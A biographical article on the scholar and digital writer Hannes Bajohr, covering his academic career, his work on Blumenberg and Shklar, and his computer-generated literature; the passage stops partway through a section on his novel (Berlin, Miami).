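# Hannes Bajohr: his academic career, digital writing and work on AI

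## Education and academic posts

Hannes Bajohr (born in Berlin in 1984) is a scholar of German literature, philosophy and media who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He also writes digital literature, which depends on computation for its making or form, not only for its distribution. Both his scholarship and his literary writing bear on large language models, neural networks that can generate text because they are trained on large amounts of it to predict what comes next. Once a machine produces readable prose, old questions in literary study about who counts as an author and what readers expect of a text also become questions about AI.

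Bajohr argues that engineers alone cannot settle whether an AI can create art or literature. He spoke at an event in Bern in February 2025 on AI in education, art and society. According to Beyeler (2025) in *Mensch, Maschine, Macht*, a report written with the help of AI, he considers the question social, not technical. Little of his formal training involved computers, which he came to through philosophy and editing letters.

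### Humboldt University

Bajohr studied philosophy, German literature and history at Humboldt University in Berlin. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to about 2019, is the fullest source for these years. He worked at Humboldt as a teaching and research assistant from 2004 to 2009. In 2005 he co-edited a journal issue devoted to the letters between the writers Alfred Andersch and Günter Eich. In 2008 and 2009 he taught two courses on edition philology, the craft of establishing a reliable text from manuscripts, letters and earlier printings. One covered theory, and the other was a practical course using the correspondence of the writer Peter Weiss. Bajohr and Angela Abmeier published Weiss's letters to Henriette Itta Blumenthal as a book in 2011.

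He took his M.A. with distinction in 2010. His thesis on Hannah Arendt, the German-American political thinker, won the Carl und Max Schneider Stiftung's award for an outstanding master's thesis in Humboldt's philosophy department. According to ELMCIP, a database of electronic literature, it was published in 2011 as *Dimensionen der Öffentlichkeit: Politik und Erkenntnis bei Hannah Arendt* ("Dimensions of the Public Sphere: Politics and Knowledge in Hannah Arendt").

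### Columbia University

In 2010 Bajohr moved to New York as a faculty fellow in Columbia University's Department of Germanic Languages and Literatures. He received an M.Phil. there in 2013 and a Ph.D. with departmental distinction in 2017.

His dissertation was about a philosopher, though his degree was in languages and literatures. German departments in the United States often teach the thought and culture of the German-speaking countries along with the language. In its course guide for 2020–21, UC Berkeley offered language and literature classes in German, Dutch and Yiddish, as well as courses in English on German philosophy, linguistics, political culture and cinema. Its doctoral programme in German had ties to Comparative Literature, to Film and Media and to a graduate group in critical theory. Small colleges cover a similar range. Reed College's *German Department* page lists media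 theory, psychoanalysis, idealist philosophy and genocide studies among the fields of its teaching staff. Someone who works on philosophy, media and novels can therefore spend a career in such a department, while a German university would more likely make him choose among the three.

The dissertation, *History and Metaphor: Hans Blumenberg's Theory of Language*, reconstructs what the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1920–1996) thought about language and how this shaped the rest of his work. Bajohr's supervisors at Columbia were Harro Müller and Andreas Huyssen, and the readers were Oliver Simons, Paul Fleming and the social philosopher Axel Honneth. Honneth had written the preface to Bajohr's 2013 German edition of *The Liberalism of Fear*, an essay by the American political theorist Judith Shklar. In 2016 Bajohr translated an essay by Müller on Theodor W. Adorno's aesthetics.

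Bajohr's dissertation drew on everything Blumenberg had published and on unpublished material from Blumenberg's papers, which are in the German Literary Archives in Marbach. A Max Kade Dissertation Grant in 2014 and a Suhrkamp stipend in 2016 paid for his research there.

He taught for most of his time in New York. Between 2011 and 2017 he gave elementary and intermediate German classes, as doctoral students in language departments usually do. In 2015–16 he was also a preceptor, an advanced graduate student in charge of a class, in Columbia's Core Curriculum, the courses required of all its undergraduates. He taught Contemporary Civilization, a two-semester course in moral and political thought. He represented his department's graduate students in 2012–13. In 2012 he helped to organise the department's graduate conference, on the future of philology, and he and three colleagues published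 the proceedings in 2014.

While working on his doctorate, Bajohr also published on digital literature. In 2014 the German monthly *Merkur* printed his essay on contemporary literature and the fear of the digital. In 2016 he edited *Code und Konzept*, a collection on literature and the digital, and in 2017 his translation of the American poet Kenneth Goldsmith's *Uncreative Writing* appeared. He therefore had a modest record in the field by the time he received his degree, though his dissertation title does not suggest it. He was working on both Blumenberg and digital literature years before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

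### The Center for Literary and Cultural Research in Berlin

Bajohr's first post after the doctorate was at the Zentrum für Literatur- und Kulturforschung (ZfL), the Center for Literary and Cultural Research in Berlin. He started on 1 October 2017 and stayed until 31 October 2019, according to the staff lists in the ZfL's *Jahresbericht 2017* and *Jahresbericht 2019* (2021), respectively.

The ZfL is a research institute that owes its existence to German reunification. In 1991 the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises Germany's federal and state governments on research, recommended that part of the humanities research at East Germany's Academy of Sciences continue in new centres while the academy itself closed (Wissenschaftsrat, 2018). When the council assessed the ZfL in January 2018, a few months after Bajohr's arrival, the centre was not a separate legal entity, and an association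 called Geisteswissenschaftliche Zentren Berlin ran it. "Leibniz" was added later to form its present name, Leibniz Center for Literary and Cultural Research.

Since the end of 2015 the centre had organised its research into three areas: the history of theory, world literature, and "Lebenswissen", or knowledge of life. In 2019 the history of theory area included a project on Blumenberg's "variations on the end of theory". Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded Bajohr's own project from 2017 to 2019. The ZfL's *Negative Anthropology. History and Potential of a Discursive Formation* describes its subject as a strand of twentieth-century German thought that centred on the human being but refused to define a human essence.

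Two of the meetings he organised at the ZfL led to books. A workshop in January 2019 dealt with the return of the human being in debates about the Anthropocene, the proposed geological era defined by human intervention, and he published a volume under the same title in 2020. From 10 to 12 October 2019, less than three weeks before he left, he ran an international conference, "Hans Blumenberg: Neue Zugänge zum Werk" ("New Approaches to the Work"), at Berlin's Akademie der Künste with the centre's director, Eva Geulen, and its deputy director, Daniel Weidner. He and Geulen published *Blumenbergs Verfahren*, a collection with nearly the same subtitle, in 2022. The project itself led to *Negative Anthropologie*, which he edited with Sebastian Edinger and published in 2021. In 2020 Cornell published *History, Metaphors, Fables*, a Blumenberg reader of more than 600 pages that he edited and translated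 with Florian Fuchs and Joe Paul Kroll. Most of the work he began at the ZfL was published after he left, so his interests predate the publications that reflect them.

Bajohr continued his digital work while in Berlin. In November 2017, his second month in the post, he lectured at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg on *Megawatt*, a computer-generated book by the American poet and programmer Nick Montfort. In the winter semester of 2018 he taught courses at two universities. At Humboldt, in cultural studies, he taught "Spielarten negativer Anthropologie" ("Varieties of Negative Anthropology"), in effect a course version of his research project. At the University of Basel in Switzerland, in media studies, he taught "Was ist und wie schreibt man digitale Literatur?" ("What Is Digital Literature and How Do You Write It?"). The only evidence for the Basel course is Bajohr's own list of his teaching,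 but there is no reason to doubt it, and he went to Basel next.

### Basel and Zurich

Bajohr moved to the University of Basel in the autumn of 2019 for a postdoctoral post in media studies. When he appeared at the ZfL's literature days on 22 and 23 November that year, the ZfL gave his affiliation as "ZfL/Universität Basel". He still had a Basel affiliation in 2021, when he and Edinger published *Negative Anthropologie*. The date the post ended is unconfirmed.

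Much of media studies in the German-speaking countries concerns the history of the devices people use to record, store and process information, and how those devices affect thought, rather than the press and broadcasting. This is true of the Basel seminar (a small university department), which belongs to the Department Arts Media Philosophy and where Markus Krajewski holds the chair of media history and media theory. Bajohr found colleagues there who were interested in reading computer programs as texts. In 2024 he and Krajewski published *Quellcodekritik: Zur Philologie von Algorithmen*, on source-code criticism, which applies philological methods to the text of programs. This was not a great change for Bajohr, who had begun by editing writers' letters. The seminar also issued one of his papers on machine-written text, *Artificial and Post-Artificial Texts*, as the seventh in its series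 of working papers.

After Basel, Bajohr went to the Collegium Helveticum in Zurich. The dates are again unconfirmed, but two short biographies give the same order, one in the ZfL's lecture announcement *Wednesday lecture* (2025) and one from Lucerne's university of applied sciences and arts, HSLU (2024). His time in Zurich must therefore fall between the end of 2019 and his move to California. The Collegium is an institute for advanced study, which gives scholars a fellowship and time for their own research. The technical university ETH, the University of Zurich and the Zurich University of the Arts run it jointly. According to *Collegium Helveticum*, a profile by NetIAS, a network of such institutes, its purpose is to bring the humanities and the sciences into conversation with the arts, and its fellowships are partly for early-career researchers. This combination suited Bajohr well, since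 he also makes literature with software.

Bajohr received two honours for his digital work in these years. In 2022 he held the Hildesheim Poetics Lecture, one of several German lectureships in which writers explain how they write. In 2024 the Electronic Literature Organization gave him its N. Katherine Hayles Award for Criticism of Electronic Literature. That year he also published an introduction to digital literature with Simon Roloff and co-edited, with Moritz Hiller, an issue of the journal *Text+Kritik* on large language models and the writing subject.

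### Berkeley

Bajohr then joined Berkeley's Department of German as an assistant professor, probably in 2024. HSLU described him in December of that year as having "recently joined", but his exact starting date is unconfirmed.

He has kept up his ties to his earlier employers. In June 2025 he returned to the ZfL to lecture on models of the world in literature and AI. In early 2025 Krajewski's chair at Basel advertised a three-year doctoral position on prompting, the practice of steering an AI model through written instructions. The notice, the University of Basel's *PhD position at the Department of Media Studies*, stated that the candidate would carry out the project in cooperation with Berkeley and named Bajohr as the partner there.

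The position is part of a project that Krajewski leads and a Zurich foundation funds from 2025 to 2028. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Assisted Thinking*, the project traces a history of AI that begins long before the computer, with the writing desks and filing cabinets of baroque scholars, which it treats as devices that assisted thought. Its central concept is assistance. Krajewski's group assumes that human and machine share the work of thinking unequally, and sets aside whether the machine will replace the human. The other half of the project concerns the prompt and how it changes the use of language. The doctoral position and Bajohr's part belong to this half.

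Bajohr was still an assistant professor in January 2026, when he gave a talk at Stanford on novels and language models. The announcement from Stanford University's *Digital Aesthetics* lists his fields as media studies, political philosophy, philosophical anthropology and theories of the digital. His work in political philosophy and philosophical anthropology goes back to his years in Berlin and New York, when he worked on Arendt, Shklar and Blumenberg.

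## The philosophy he works from: Blumenberg and Shklar

### Hans Blumenberg

Blumenberg grew up in Lübeck, and the Nazi state persecuted him as partly Jewish. Bajohr pointed out, in an interview that he and his co-editors Florian Fuchs and Joe Paul Kroll gave to Catlin and Hines (2020), that Blumenberg owed his survival to members of the Nazi party. The factory owner Heinrich Dräger employed him from 1943 to 1945 and kept telling the authorities that Blumenberg was indispensable. In 1945 the authorities deported him to a labour camp. Dräger helped to get him out, and his former driving instructor then took him in. After the war Blumenberg became a professor of philosophy and wrote long books on how Europeans have understood the world. The best known is *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). More than a dozen further volumes from his papers have appeared since his death.

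He started from phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, which Edmund Husserl founded. He took from Husserl the idea of the life-world, the familiar world people deal with before they form concepts or theories about it.

Blumenberg changed direction several times, and Bajohr is wary of reducing him to one idea. By Bajohr's account, Blumenberg spent the 1960s asking how past ages understood reality, turned to human nature in the 1970s, and studied fables and anecdotes in the 1980s. His politics also changed, from Catholic in the 1940s to liberal in the 1960s and more conservative later. The philosopher Odo Marquard built his interpretation of Blumenberg around the phrase "absolutism of reality", meaning the overwhelming power of a world indifferent to human wishes. Bajohr finds the phrase useful for Blumenberg's work of the 1970s but reductive as a summary of his thought.

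### Language as a weak medium

Bajohr's dissertation follows the subject of language through these changes. Its main claim, according to his CV, is that Blumenberg thought of language as a "weak" medium of expression, and that this idea informs Blumenberg's work on metaphor, history, art and politics.

In *Paradigms for a Metaphorology* (1960), Blumenberg argued that people use some metaphors to answer questions that no concept can answer, such as what truth is like or what the world is as a whole. He called these "absolute metaphors" because nobody can translate them into literal terms without losing what they express. He therefore thought philosophers could never reach René Descartes's ideal of using only clear and distinct concepts, which would make every figure of speech in philosophy a stopgap until the exact term was found. Metaphorology is the study of absolute metaphors and of how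 they shape the thinking of an age.

His 1957 essay on light as a metaphor for truth shows how this works. In Plato's story of the cave, a prisoner who has seen only shadows turns round, climbs out and eventually looks at the sun. Anyone who pictures truth as sunlight assumes that reality shows itself and that people need only face the right way. Other writers have pictured truth as something to be won in a struggle, which makes sense only if reality is evasive. Early Christians took over the metaphor of light from the Greeks. In the early modern period the light was increasingly artificial, a lamp that an investigator points at whatever he wants to examine. Truth then depends on human method and on where someone chooses to look. A reader can work out these assumptions from a philosopher's images, even if the philosopher never stated them.

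The method has an obvious weakness, which is that a metaphor can outlive the belief behind it. People still say that the sun rises, though few believe that it goes round the earth. A single phrase therefore proves little, and a metaphorologist has to show that the image affects the writer's argument. Fuchs told Catlin and Hines that metaphorology had "more or less failed" as a method, and that he knew of no other metaphorologist. Bajohr was more positive, saying in the second part of the interview that Blumenberg's attention to the metaphors behind an argument had been hugely influential in Germany, in literary studies and art history as well as philosophy. The two views are compatible, since scholars can learn to notice metaphors without adopting Blumenberg's programme.

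Bajohr reads Blumenberg's metaphorology as a means of finding out an age's "concept of reality", the conditions that something had to meet to count as real. This concept is central to Blumenberg's theory of history and also bears on his aesthetics. In a 1964 essay, Blumenberg argued that modern people take as real whatever holds together consistently, and that this made the novel possible, because a writer can also build a world that holds together. Other essays, several of which Bajohr translated, deal with ambiguity in art. Poets can make use of the several meanings a word has, while scientists try to give each term only one.

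Blumenberg was also cautious about drawing historical conclusions from shared vocabulary. The philosopher Karl Löwith had argued that the modern belief in progress was the Christian hope of salvation in worldly form. Blumenberg objected that this assumes something passed unchanged from one age to the next under a new name. He thought modern thinkers had inherited questions from Christianity and answered them in their own way. Weidner, in *TRANSITIONS, THRESHOLDS, TRADITIONS*, observes some irony in his alternative. Blumenberg rejected one sweeping story about the origin of modernity but told another that was just as sweeping, in which the modern age overcame Gnosticism, the ancient belief that an inferior or evil god made the material world.

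Blumenberg's political thought starts from the same point about reality. The jurist Carl Schmitt held that politics comes before everything else and requires a strong state. In "The Concept of Reality and the Theory of the State" (1968/69), another essay that Bajohr translated, Blumenberg replied that ideas of what is real have changed over time. On Bajohr's reading, this means no politician can appeal to a permanent standard of reality to justify drastic measures. Blumenberg preferred politicians to make a show of decisiveness in words. People who cannot prove they are right have to persuade each other, and he saw this as a reason to value rhetoric. Bajohr calls the position a "political anti-absolutism". It is a good argument against leaders who claim special access to reality, but it helps less in a real emergency, when a government has to act on some view of the facts.

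Language was at first central to Blumenberg's thought, but Bajohr (2017), in *History and Metaphor*, describes how it later became one tool among others for human survival. Blumenberg began to study everything that people find meaningful, whether or not they put it into words, under the heading of "significances". The historians Ernst Müller and Falko Schmieder place Blumenberg within historical semantics, the study of how meanings change. Bajohr accepts this for the early work, but thinks that a theory that includes nonverbal expression has gone beyond semantics.

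He disagrees more sharply with Anselm Haverkamp and Dirk Mende. They read *Paradigms* and other writings of the 1960s as a hidden argument with Martin Heidegger, whose philosophy centres on what it means to be. Bajohr thinks Husserl mattered far more. Blumenberg's teacher Ludwig Landgrebe had treated Heidegger as having found flaws in Husserl's programme and improved on it, and Bajohr argues that Blumenberg saw him the same way. Fuchs agrees that phenomenology came first, but considers Heidegger the prime example of Blumenberg's habit of criticising people without naming them. That habit makes the dispute hard to settle. Bajohr's view has the advantage of relying on a known teacher and on concepts Blumenberg used openly, while the rival reading depends more on what Blumenberg left out.

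### Technization

The part of Blumenberg's philosophy that Bajohr has applied most directly to AI concerns technology. "Technization" is Husserl's word for what happens when people use a procedure without needing to understand why it works. Suppose a pupil has to solve the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. She has learned that the solutions of ax² + bx + c = 0 are

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a.

She puts in a = 1, b = −5 and c = 6, and gets (5 ± 1) / 2, which correctly gives 3 and 2. She may have no idea how to derive the formula, but somebody once understood it, and she can now use the result without repeating the reasoning.

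Husserl thought this was dangerous. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, a late work from the 1930s, he argued that scientists since Galileo had covered the world of experience with a "garb of ideas" and then mistaken the garb for the world. They calculated successfully but forgot what their calculations had originally meant to people. He hoped phenomenology could lead them back to that meaning.

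Blumenberg answered Husserl in "Life-World and Technization", a 1963 essay that Bajohr translated for the 2020 reader. He accepted much of Husserl's description but not the conclusion that something had gone wrong. Human life is short, and if every scientist had to work through every earlier insight before using it, science would stop. Technization lets people build on what others have understood. One of his examples is the doorbell. With an old mechanical bell, the visitor pulled a handle and could feel that the movement produced the sound. With an electric bell, the visitor presses a button, the same gesture that starts many other machines, and the ring simply follows. Few people feel this as a loss, and they soon take the button for granted as part of their life-world.

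Blumenberg had been working on technology for more than a decade by then. His essay on nature and technology as a philosophical problem appeared in 1951. Mikhailovsky, in *On the Way to the “Geistesgeschichte der Technik”*, places it within an unfinished project on the intellectual history of technology. Bajohr also wrote about this period in *Hans Blumenberg's early theory of technology and history* (2019). He had already connected the term "technization" with digital literature in 2016, when he used it in the title of an essay on experimental writing and print-on-demand publishing.

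Bajohr later extended this thinking to AI, calling machine-learning systems an "extreme form" of technization in *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025). The pupil could learn to derive her formula in an afternoon, but nobody can picture the spaces with thousands of dimensions that language models depend on. Engineers routinely calculate with such spaces and can explain mathematically what a model computes, but they cannot imagine it either. Bajohr calls this an "intuition gap", and he does not share Husserl's hope of closing it. Like Blumenberg, he treats technization as a relief from having to grasp everything directly, and he regards skilled use of a system as a kind of knowledge, even when the user cannot say how the system works.

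Blumenberg's defence may not extend to language models. The pupil can trust her formula because mathematicians have proved it. No comparable proof exists for a language model's answers, so a user who relies on them without understanding them takes a larger risk. Bajohr wants people to learn how the systems are built and to gain experience of what they write, and he considers neither sufficient alone. This partly answers the objection, but it does not tell a user when to trust a particular answer.

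### Blumenberg in English

Bajohr has also helped make Blumenberg available to readers without German. *History, Metaphors, Fables* (2020), a collection he co-edited, covers four decades of Blumenberg's writing, according to its publisher. Its four parts run from history and secularization through metaphor and technology to fables and the novel. Bajohr's CV lists eight of the essays as his translations. The editors chose only pieces that Blumenberg had written to stand alone. This kept the book usable but excluded the political writings that had recently come out of his papers, because those belonged to existing books. The editors also identified some quotations that Blumenberg had left unmarked.

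Blumenberg's German is often difficult, and Bajohr was willing to change it. The first sentence of the first essay, from 1946/47, fills almost a whole column in the original. Bajohr split it up, although he knew of the suggestion that its awkwardness illustrates Blumenberg's point there about the recalcitrance of philosophical language. "There are limits to what you can ask the reader to put up with," he told Catlin and Hines. He also thought that Blumenberg's roundabout style was part of his philosophy, so simplifying it meant losing something.

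Two years later Bajohr edited *Hans Blumenberg at 101*, a special issue of the American journal *New German Critique*. It came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and in it scholars applied Blumenberg's ideas to other subjects, including artificial intelligence, the Anthropocene and media studies.

### Negative anthropology

The name of Bajohr's project at the ZfL recalls negative theology, in which believers say only what God is not. Negative anthropologists likewise refuse to define a human essence. Other twentieth-century German philosophers were more willing to do so. Arnold Gehlen, for example, described humans as animals that lack natural adaptations and make up for this with technology. A negative anthropologist will not turn such a description into a definition, because if people have to make their own way of life, nobody can say in advance what they will become.

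One of the thinkers Bajohr considered in this light is Günther Anders, who wrote in his early essays about human estrangement from the world. Some of Blumenberg's work also fits the pattern. In 1971 he wrote that an anthropologist's task was to take what is supposedly "natural" and "convict it of its 'artificiality'". But he also borrowed from Gehlen, and his view of language as a tool for survival assumes that humans have certain needs. An anthropology is difficult to keep wholly negative because explaining more about people requires making more claims about what they are like.

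Bajohr connected the subject with the Anthropocene in a 2019 essay for *Merkur* and in his workshop of the same year. Many theorists had stopped talking about "the human" in general before geologists proposed naming an era after humans. Negative anthropology offers a way to discuss what humans have done to the planet without claiming that it was in their nature. Someone could similarly debate AI without looking for the one ability that separates people from machines, though that would go beyond the project itself.

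### Judith Shklar and the liberalism of fear

In 2013 Bajohr used the phrase "negative anthropology" in the title of an essay on Judith Shklar (1928–1992). Shklar was born in Riga to a Jewish family that fled in 1939, and she spent her career teaching political theory at Harvard. The essay accompanied Bajohr's German translation of *The Liberalism of Fear*, alongside pieces by the philosophers Seyla Benhabib, Michael Walzer and Bernard Williams. In 2014 he translated Shklar's *Ordinary Vices* and published a short book on her. By 2019 he had added volumes of her writings on rights and on political obligation and exile, and he was preparing one of her writings on Hannah Arendt. He also edited an issue of the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* on what he called her "negativistic" thought.

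In her essay, first published in 1989, Shklar gives liberalism a single purpose: to secure the political conditions people need to be free. She argues that adults should be able to make as many decisions about their own lives as they can without taking the same freedom from others. She starts from cruelty, which she considers the worst thing people do to each other, rather than describing a good life or a just society, as many philosophers would. She defines cruelty as someone stronger deliberately causing someone weaker pain, primarily physical and secondarily emotional, to achieve some end.

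For Shklar, fear connects cruelty with freedom. "To be alive is to be afraid," she writes, and Bajohr took the title of his essay from this line. Fear often warns people of danger, so she does not want to abolish all of it. She is concerned with the fear of arbitrary force, when officials can arrest or beat people without good reason. Someone who lives with this fear cannot choose freely, even if nobody has touched him yet. Governments are the most able to create it, so Shklar wants to divide their power and bind it by law. She also wants citizens to form independent associations strong enough to resist. She treats rights as protections that people need against abuse, so she does not have to show that nature or God granted them.

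Shklar recognized that most people's fear of cruelty does not by itself show that it is wrong to be cruel to somebody else. She held that a liberal must also accept the ban on cruelty as a rule for everyone, whether out of respect for human dignity or because it does the most good. Bajohr returned to the subject in 2019 with a chapter on where liberal norms come from. Shklar's theory does assume that human beings can suffer and be afraid, but this is much less than a full account of human nature, which is presumably why Bajohr could call her anthropology negative.

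Walzer objects that people fear a loss only if they have something they value, so a politics of avoiding evil needs some idea of the good. Shklar can reply that people do have such ideas, and that the state should leave those ideas to them. Williams was more sympathetic, and thought her approach could reach people almost anywhere because everyone understands power and cruelty. Walzer still has a point about motivation, since citizens who agree only on what they fear may not do much for one another once the danger has passed.

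Bajohr brings Shklar and Blumenberg together in a note to *Surface Reading LLMs*. Before Blumenberg's 1966 book, Shklar had criticised writers who claimed that the idea of progress was "really only" secularized Christianity. She argued that if everything is really something else, everything starts to look the same. Bajohr similarly criticises scholars who explain today's AI entirely through older ideas such as cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication. They may be right about where the technology came from and still miss what is new about it.

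His proposal for public control of language models might also draw on the liberalism of fear, but this is an inference. Shklar's theory would support part of the proposal, because a few companies that control how millions of people write have a power that those people cannot easily escape. She would have been at least as worried about a government that controlled the same systems, so a follower of Shklar would want to know who could stop it from abusing them.

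## Writing literature with code and neural networks

Bajohr was making literature with computers before he began his dissertation. The earliest pieces in his poetry volume *Halbzeug* date from 2007, when he was a student in Berlin. He usually puts other people's texts through a procedure, a practice that belongs to conceptual writing.

### Conceptual writing and 0x0a

In conceptual writing, the author sets a rule, often for handling existing texts, and the rule produces the work. Its best-known advocate is the poet Kenneth Goldsmith, who typed out radio traffic reports for his book *Traffic* and calls himself a manager of text who rearranges what is already there. He explains this approach in *Uncreative Writing*, which Bajohr translated with Swantje Lichtenstein, according to *Hannes Bajohr*, a profile by the Berlin literature festival ilb. Conceptual writing doesn't require a computer,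 but a computer can search, cut and sort far more text than a person can.

In 2014 Bajohr and Gregor Weichbrodt founded 0x0a, a collective named after the code for a line break. In *Bajohr, Hannes*, Gilbert (2021) describes it as a laboratory for digital conceptual literature. One example of its work is Weichbrodt's *On the Road* (2014), for which he entered the places named in Jack Kerouac's novel into Google Maps and published the driving directions as a long poem.

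That year Bajohr also made the case for such work in *Schreibenlassen* (roughly "Letting Write"), published in the monthly *Merkur*. He accused German literature of being afraid of the digital. His main example was the prize-winning novelist Reinhard Jirgl, who had written that the telephone, radio and aeroplane gave literature only new themes, and who expected no more from the internet. Bajohr replied that new technology had often changed how people write as well as what they write about, as film changed narration. He was also impatient with a debate then running in the German press about whether young authors had experienced enough. He thought everyone in it took literature to mean the novel, which might be the wrong form for the subject.

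Bajohr preferred the example of the artist Brion Gysin. In the early 1960s the programmer Ian Sommerville wrote a program for Gysin that printed the words "I AM THAT I AM" in every possible order. This gives 120 lines, but only 30 of them differ, because "I" and "AM" each occur twice. Gysin called the result a poem without an author. When he republished it thirteen years later, it had 601 lines, and he had chosen the extra ones by the rhythm and the look of the page, not by a rule. Bajohr concluded that writers who hand over the making of a text still select and discard, and that the minimum of authorship may be deciding when to stop.

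### *Durchschnitt*

*Durchschnitt* ("Average", 2015) is Bajohr's plainest example of writing by rule. Its sentences come from a twenty-volume canon of German novels chosen by the critic Marcel Reich-Ranicki and published in 2002. According to Haus für Poesie, a Berlin poetry centre, Bajohr used Python to find the average sentence length, discarded every sentence of a different length, and sorted the rest alphabetically. The average was 18 words, he told Aust in *Das Schreiben unter digitalen Bedingungen* (2019), and each letter of the alphabet became a chapter.

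The same steps work on an invented corpus of five sentences:

- The doctor closed his bag. (5 words)
- Nobody answered. (2)
- Snow fell on the harbour. (5)
- In spring they sold the house by auction. (8)
- Anna waited by the door. (5)

The average is (5 + 2 + 5 + 8 + 5) / 5 = 5 words. The two-word and eight-word sentences drop out, and the other three, in alphabetical order, make the finished work: "Anna waited by the door. Snow fell on the harbour. The doctor closed his bag." Many readers will see a winter night and a patient who has just died, though nobody planned that story.

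The real book has the same effect in places. In *Cohesion Without Coherence*, Bajohr (2024) quotes a passage from the chapter for D in which a woman puts a box back in her desk, stars appear at the edge of the clouds, and a character from Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks* bursts into tears in the street. The German words for "then" and "after that" both begin with D, so alphabetical order puts them close together and the sentences sound like a sequence of events, but the effect does not last. Bajohr knows of only one person who has read the whole book, his publisher, who reports that it causes headaches.

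Bajohr wrote none of these sentences, but he did make decisions. He told Aust that a canon is already a way of coping with more books than anyone can read, and that he simply replaced the critic's standard of quality with a number. He calls this a secondary level of writing, where the author formulates rules instead of sentences. He does not think that machines abolish the author, since his name is still on the cover, but he would like to be rid of the idea of the author as a genius whose life guarantees that the work is authentic. *Durchschnitt* gives more support to his view that the author remains than to his rejection of genius. The rule is his, but whatever is good in a single sentence still comes from Mann or another novelist, so the book divides authorship between people without showing that talent is irrelevant.

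### *Code und Konzept* and *Halbzeug*

The title of Bajohr's 2016 anthology *Code und Konzept* refers to an analogy he has often used. A concept produces a text much as a program produces its output, and the author may carry out the concept with or without code. He is therefore less strict than the code poets, who treat the program itself as part of the poem. He does not publish his scripts, and he often uses ready-made software. He told Aust that he can judge a concept only once he sees what comes out, and he does not accept the purist view that the execution hardly matters if the concept is good.

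*Halbzeug* (2018) collects poems made on these principles. The title is the industrial word for semi-finished goods, such as sheet metal, and Bajohr thinks that all digital text is semi-finished because anyone can process it again. In *Schreibenlassen* he supports this idea by citing Blumenberg's remark about the poet Paul Valéry that finishing a work is only an arbitrary cut in a process.

Bajohr made the poem "Was man muss (Managementkorpus)" ("What One Must Do (Management Corpus)") with a simple rule, according to the note beneath it in *Halbzeug* (Bajohr, 2018). He took eight German guides to careers, management and public speaking, and used a concordance program, which lists every occurrence of a phrase, to find the sentences of up to 140 characters that begin with "Sie müssen" ("You must"). He then sorted them by length. The poem opens with curt orders to be tough and to be honest.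 The demands get worse as the lines get longer, and the last is an order to change your life and all your plans, "or you will die". It may also remind German readers of "You must change your life", the end of a famous Rilke poem about a statue.

The search matches the form of the words and ignores their meaning, which produces some of the comedy. "Sie" can mean "they" as well as "you", so a line that presumably said goals must be "realistically attainable" now seems to demand this of the reader. Bajohr added no words of his own. Each piece of advice was probably harmless in its original book, but together they sound like a threat.

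Bajohr intervenes more in some poems than in others. He ran text-recognition software on a picture poem by Guillaume Apollinaire and left the resulting jumble of letters unchanged. For "20 Opfer" ("20 Victims" or "20 Sacrifices"), he collected Kafka's uses of the word "Opfer", arranged them by hand and blanked out parts of the lines. In another group, he replaced the words of well-known poems with synonyms from Microsoft Word and corrected the grammar. In a poem by Ilse Aichinger, the post became the intelligence service and the moon became a "Trabant", a word for a satellite and the name of an East German car.

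The newspaper taz found the book often funny and sometimes very illuminating. Counterpath Press' *Blanks* is the English edition.

### From rules to patterns

Bajohr began to experiment with machine learning soon after *Halbzeug*. For a piece published in October 2018, he trained a program on Wikipedia's list of German proverbs and had it generate 33 new ones. They were mostly gibberish, such as "Wo kein Sau, mild ihr einen Boden", but they looked like proverbs. Many began with "where" or "when", and the farmer, a stock figure in German proverbs, also appeared. Bajohr had not written a rule for these patterns and could only guess at the rule the program was following. He suggested to Aust that this was "tertiary" authorship, because he had designed a rule for producing the rule.

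*Algorithmic Empathy* (Bajohr, 2020) calls writing with explicit, step-by-step rules "sequential" and writing with neural networks "connectionist". The title refers to a reader's understanding of how a work came about, not empathy with the artist's feelings. Bajohr presented the paper in Santa Barbara and Braunschweig and published it in Basel.

Bajohr's example of sequential writing is Nick Montfort's *Megawatt*, on which he had lectured in 2017. It is based on Samuel Beckett's novel *Watt*, where the voices in a man's head sing, cry, state and murmur, one at a time and in combination. Montfort wrote a program that generates the passage and then added four more verbs, which raised the number of possible combinations from 15 to 255, counting single verbs. Anyone who reads the code can see the rule that generates the text and change the list of verbs.

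Bajohr takes *Megawatt* as a sign that Beckett was already writing like an algorithm. But in the passage he quotes, Beckett gives only 14 of the 15 combinations, leaving out the one in which the voices sing, state and murmur. Beckett is less consistent than the program, which fits Bajohr's remark in *Schreibenlassen* that rule-bound artists are most interesting where they break their rules.

Neural networks do not offer this kind of insight. A network contains a great many numbers, called weights, which a program repeatedly adjusts during training to reduce the difference between the network's output and the examples. No single weight stands for a word or a rule. Bajohr's example is *Sunspring* (2016), a film script that Ross Goodwin generated with a network trained on more than 300 science-fiction scripts. It has the shape of a script, but in one stage direction a character fights "the security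 force of the particles of a transmission on his face". Reading the output many times would not reveal exactly how the network produced this line.

Neural networks also run on code that people can read, but unlike the code of a conventional text generator, it doesn't show why one word follows another. Bajohr argued that critics should take this technical difference seriously and stop asking whether a machine is as creative as a person. He admired the programmer and poet Allison Parrish, who trained an image-generating network on pictures of words. The network produced shapes that look like writing but mean nothing, which shows that it had handled the words only as patterns of pixels.

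A longer version of the article appeared in the journal *Configurations* in 2022. Bajohr has kept the distinction since, and in 2024 he and Krajewski used it to divide *Quellcodekritik*, their collection on reading source code, into two parts.

### *(Berlin, Miami)*

Bajohr's novel *(Berlin, Miami)* came out in 2023 with Rohstoff, an imprint of Matthes & Seitz Berlin. He wanted to test an argument by the literary scholar Angus Fletcher, who holds that computers cannot tell stories because stories need causes and computers register only correlations. In E. M. Forster's example, "The king died and then the queen died" is only a sequence, and adding "of grief" turns it into a plot. Fletcher thinks that a computer can link fire with smoke but cannot determine which causes the other.

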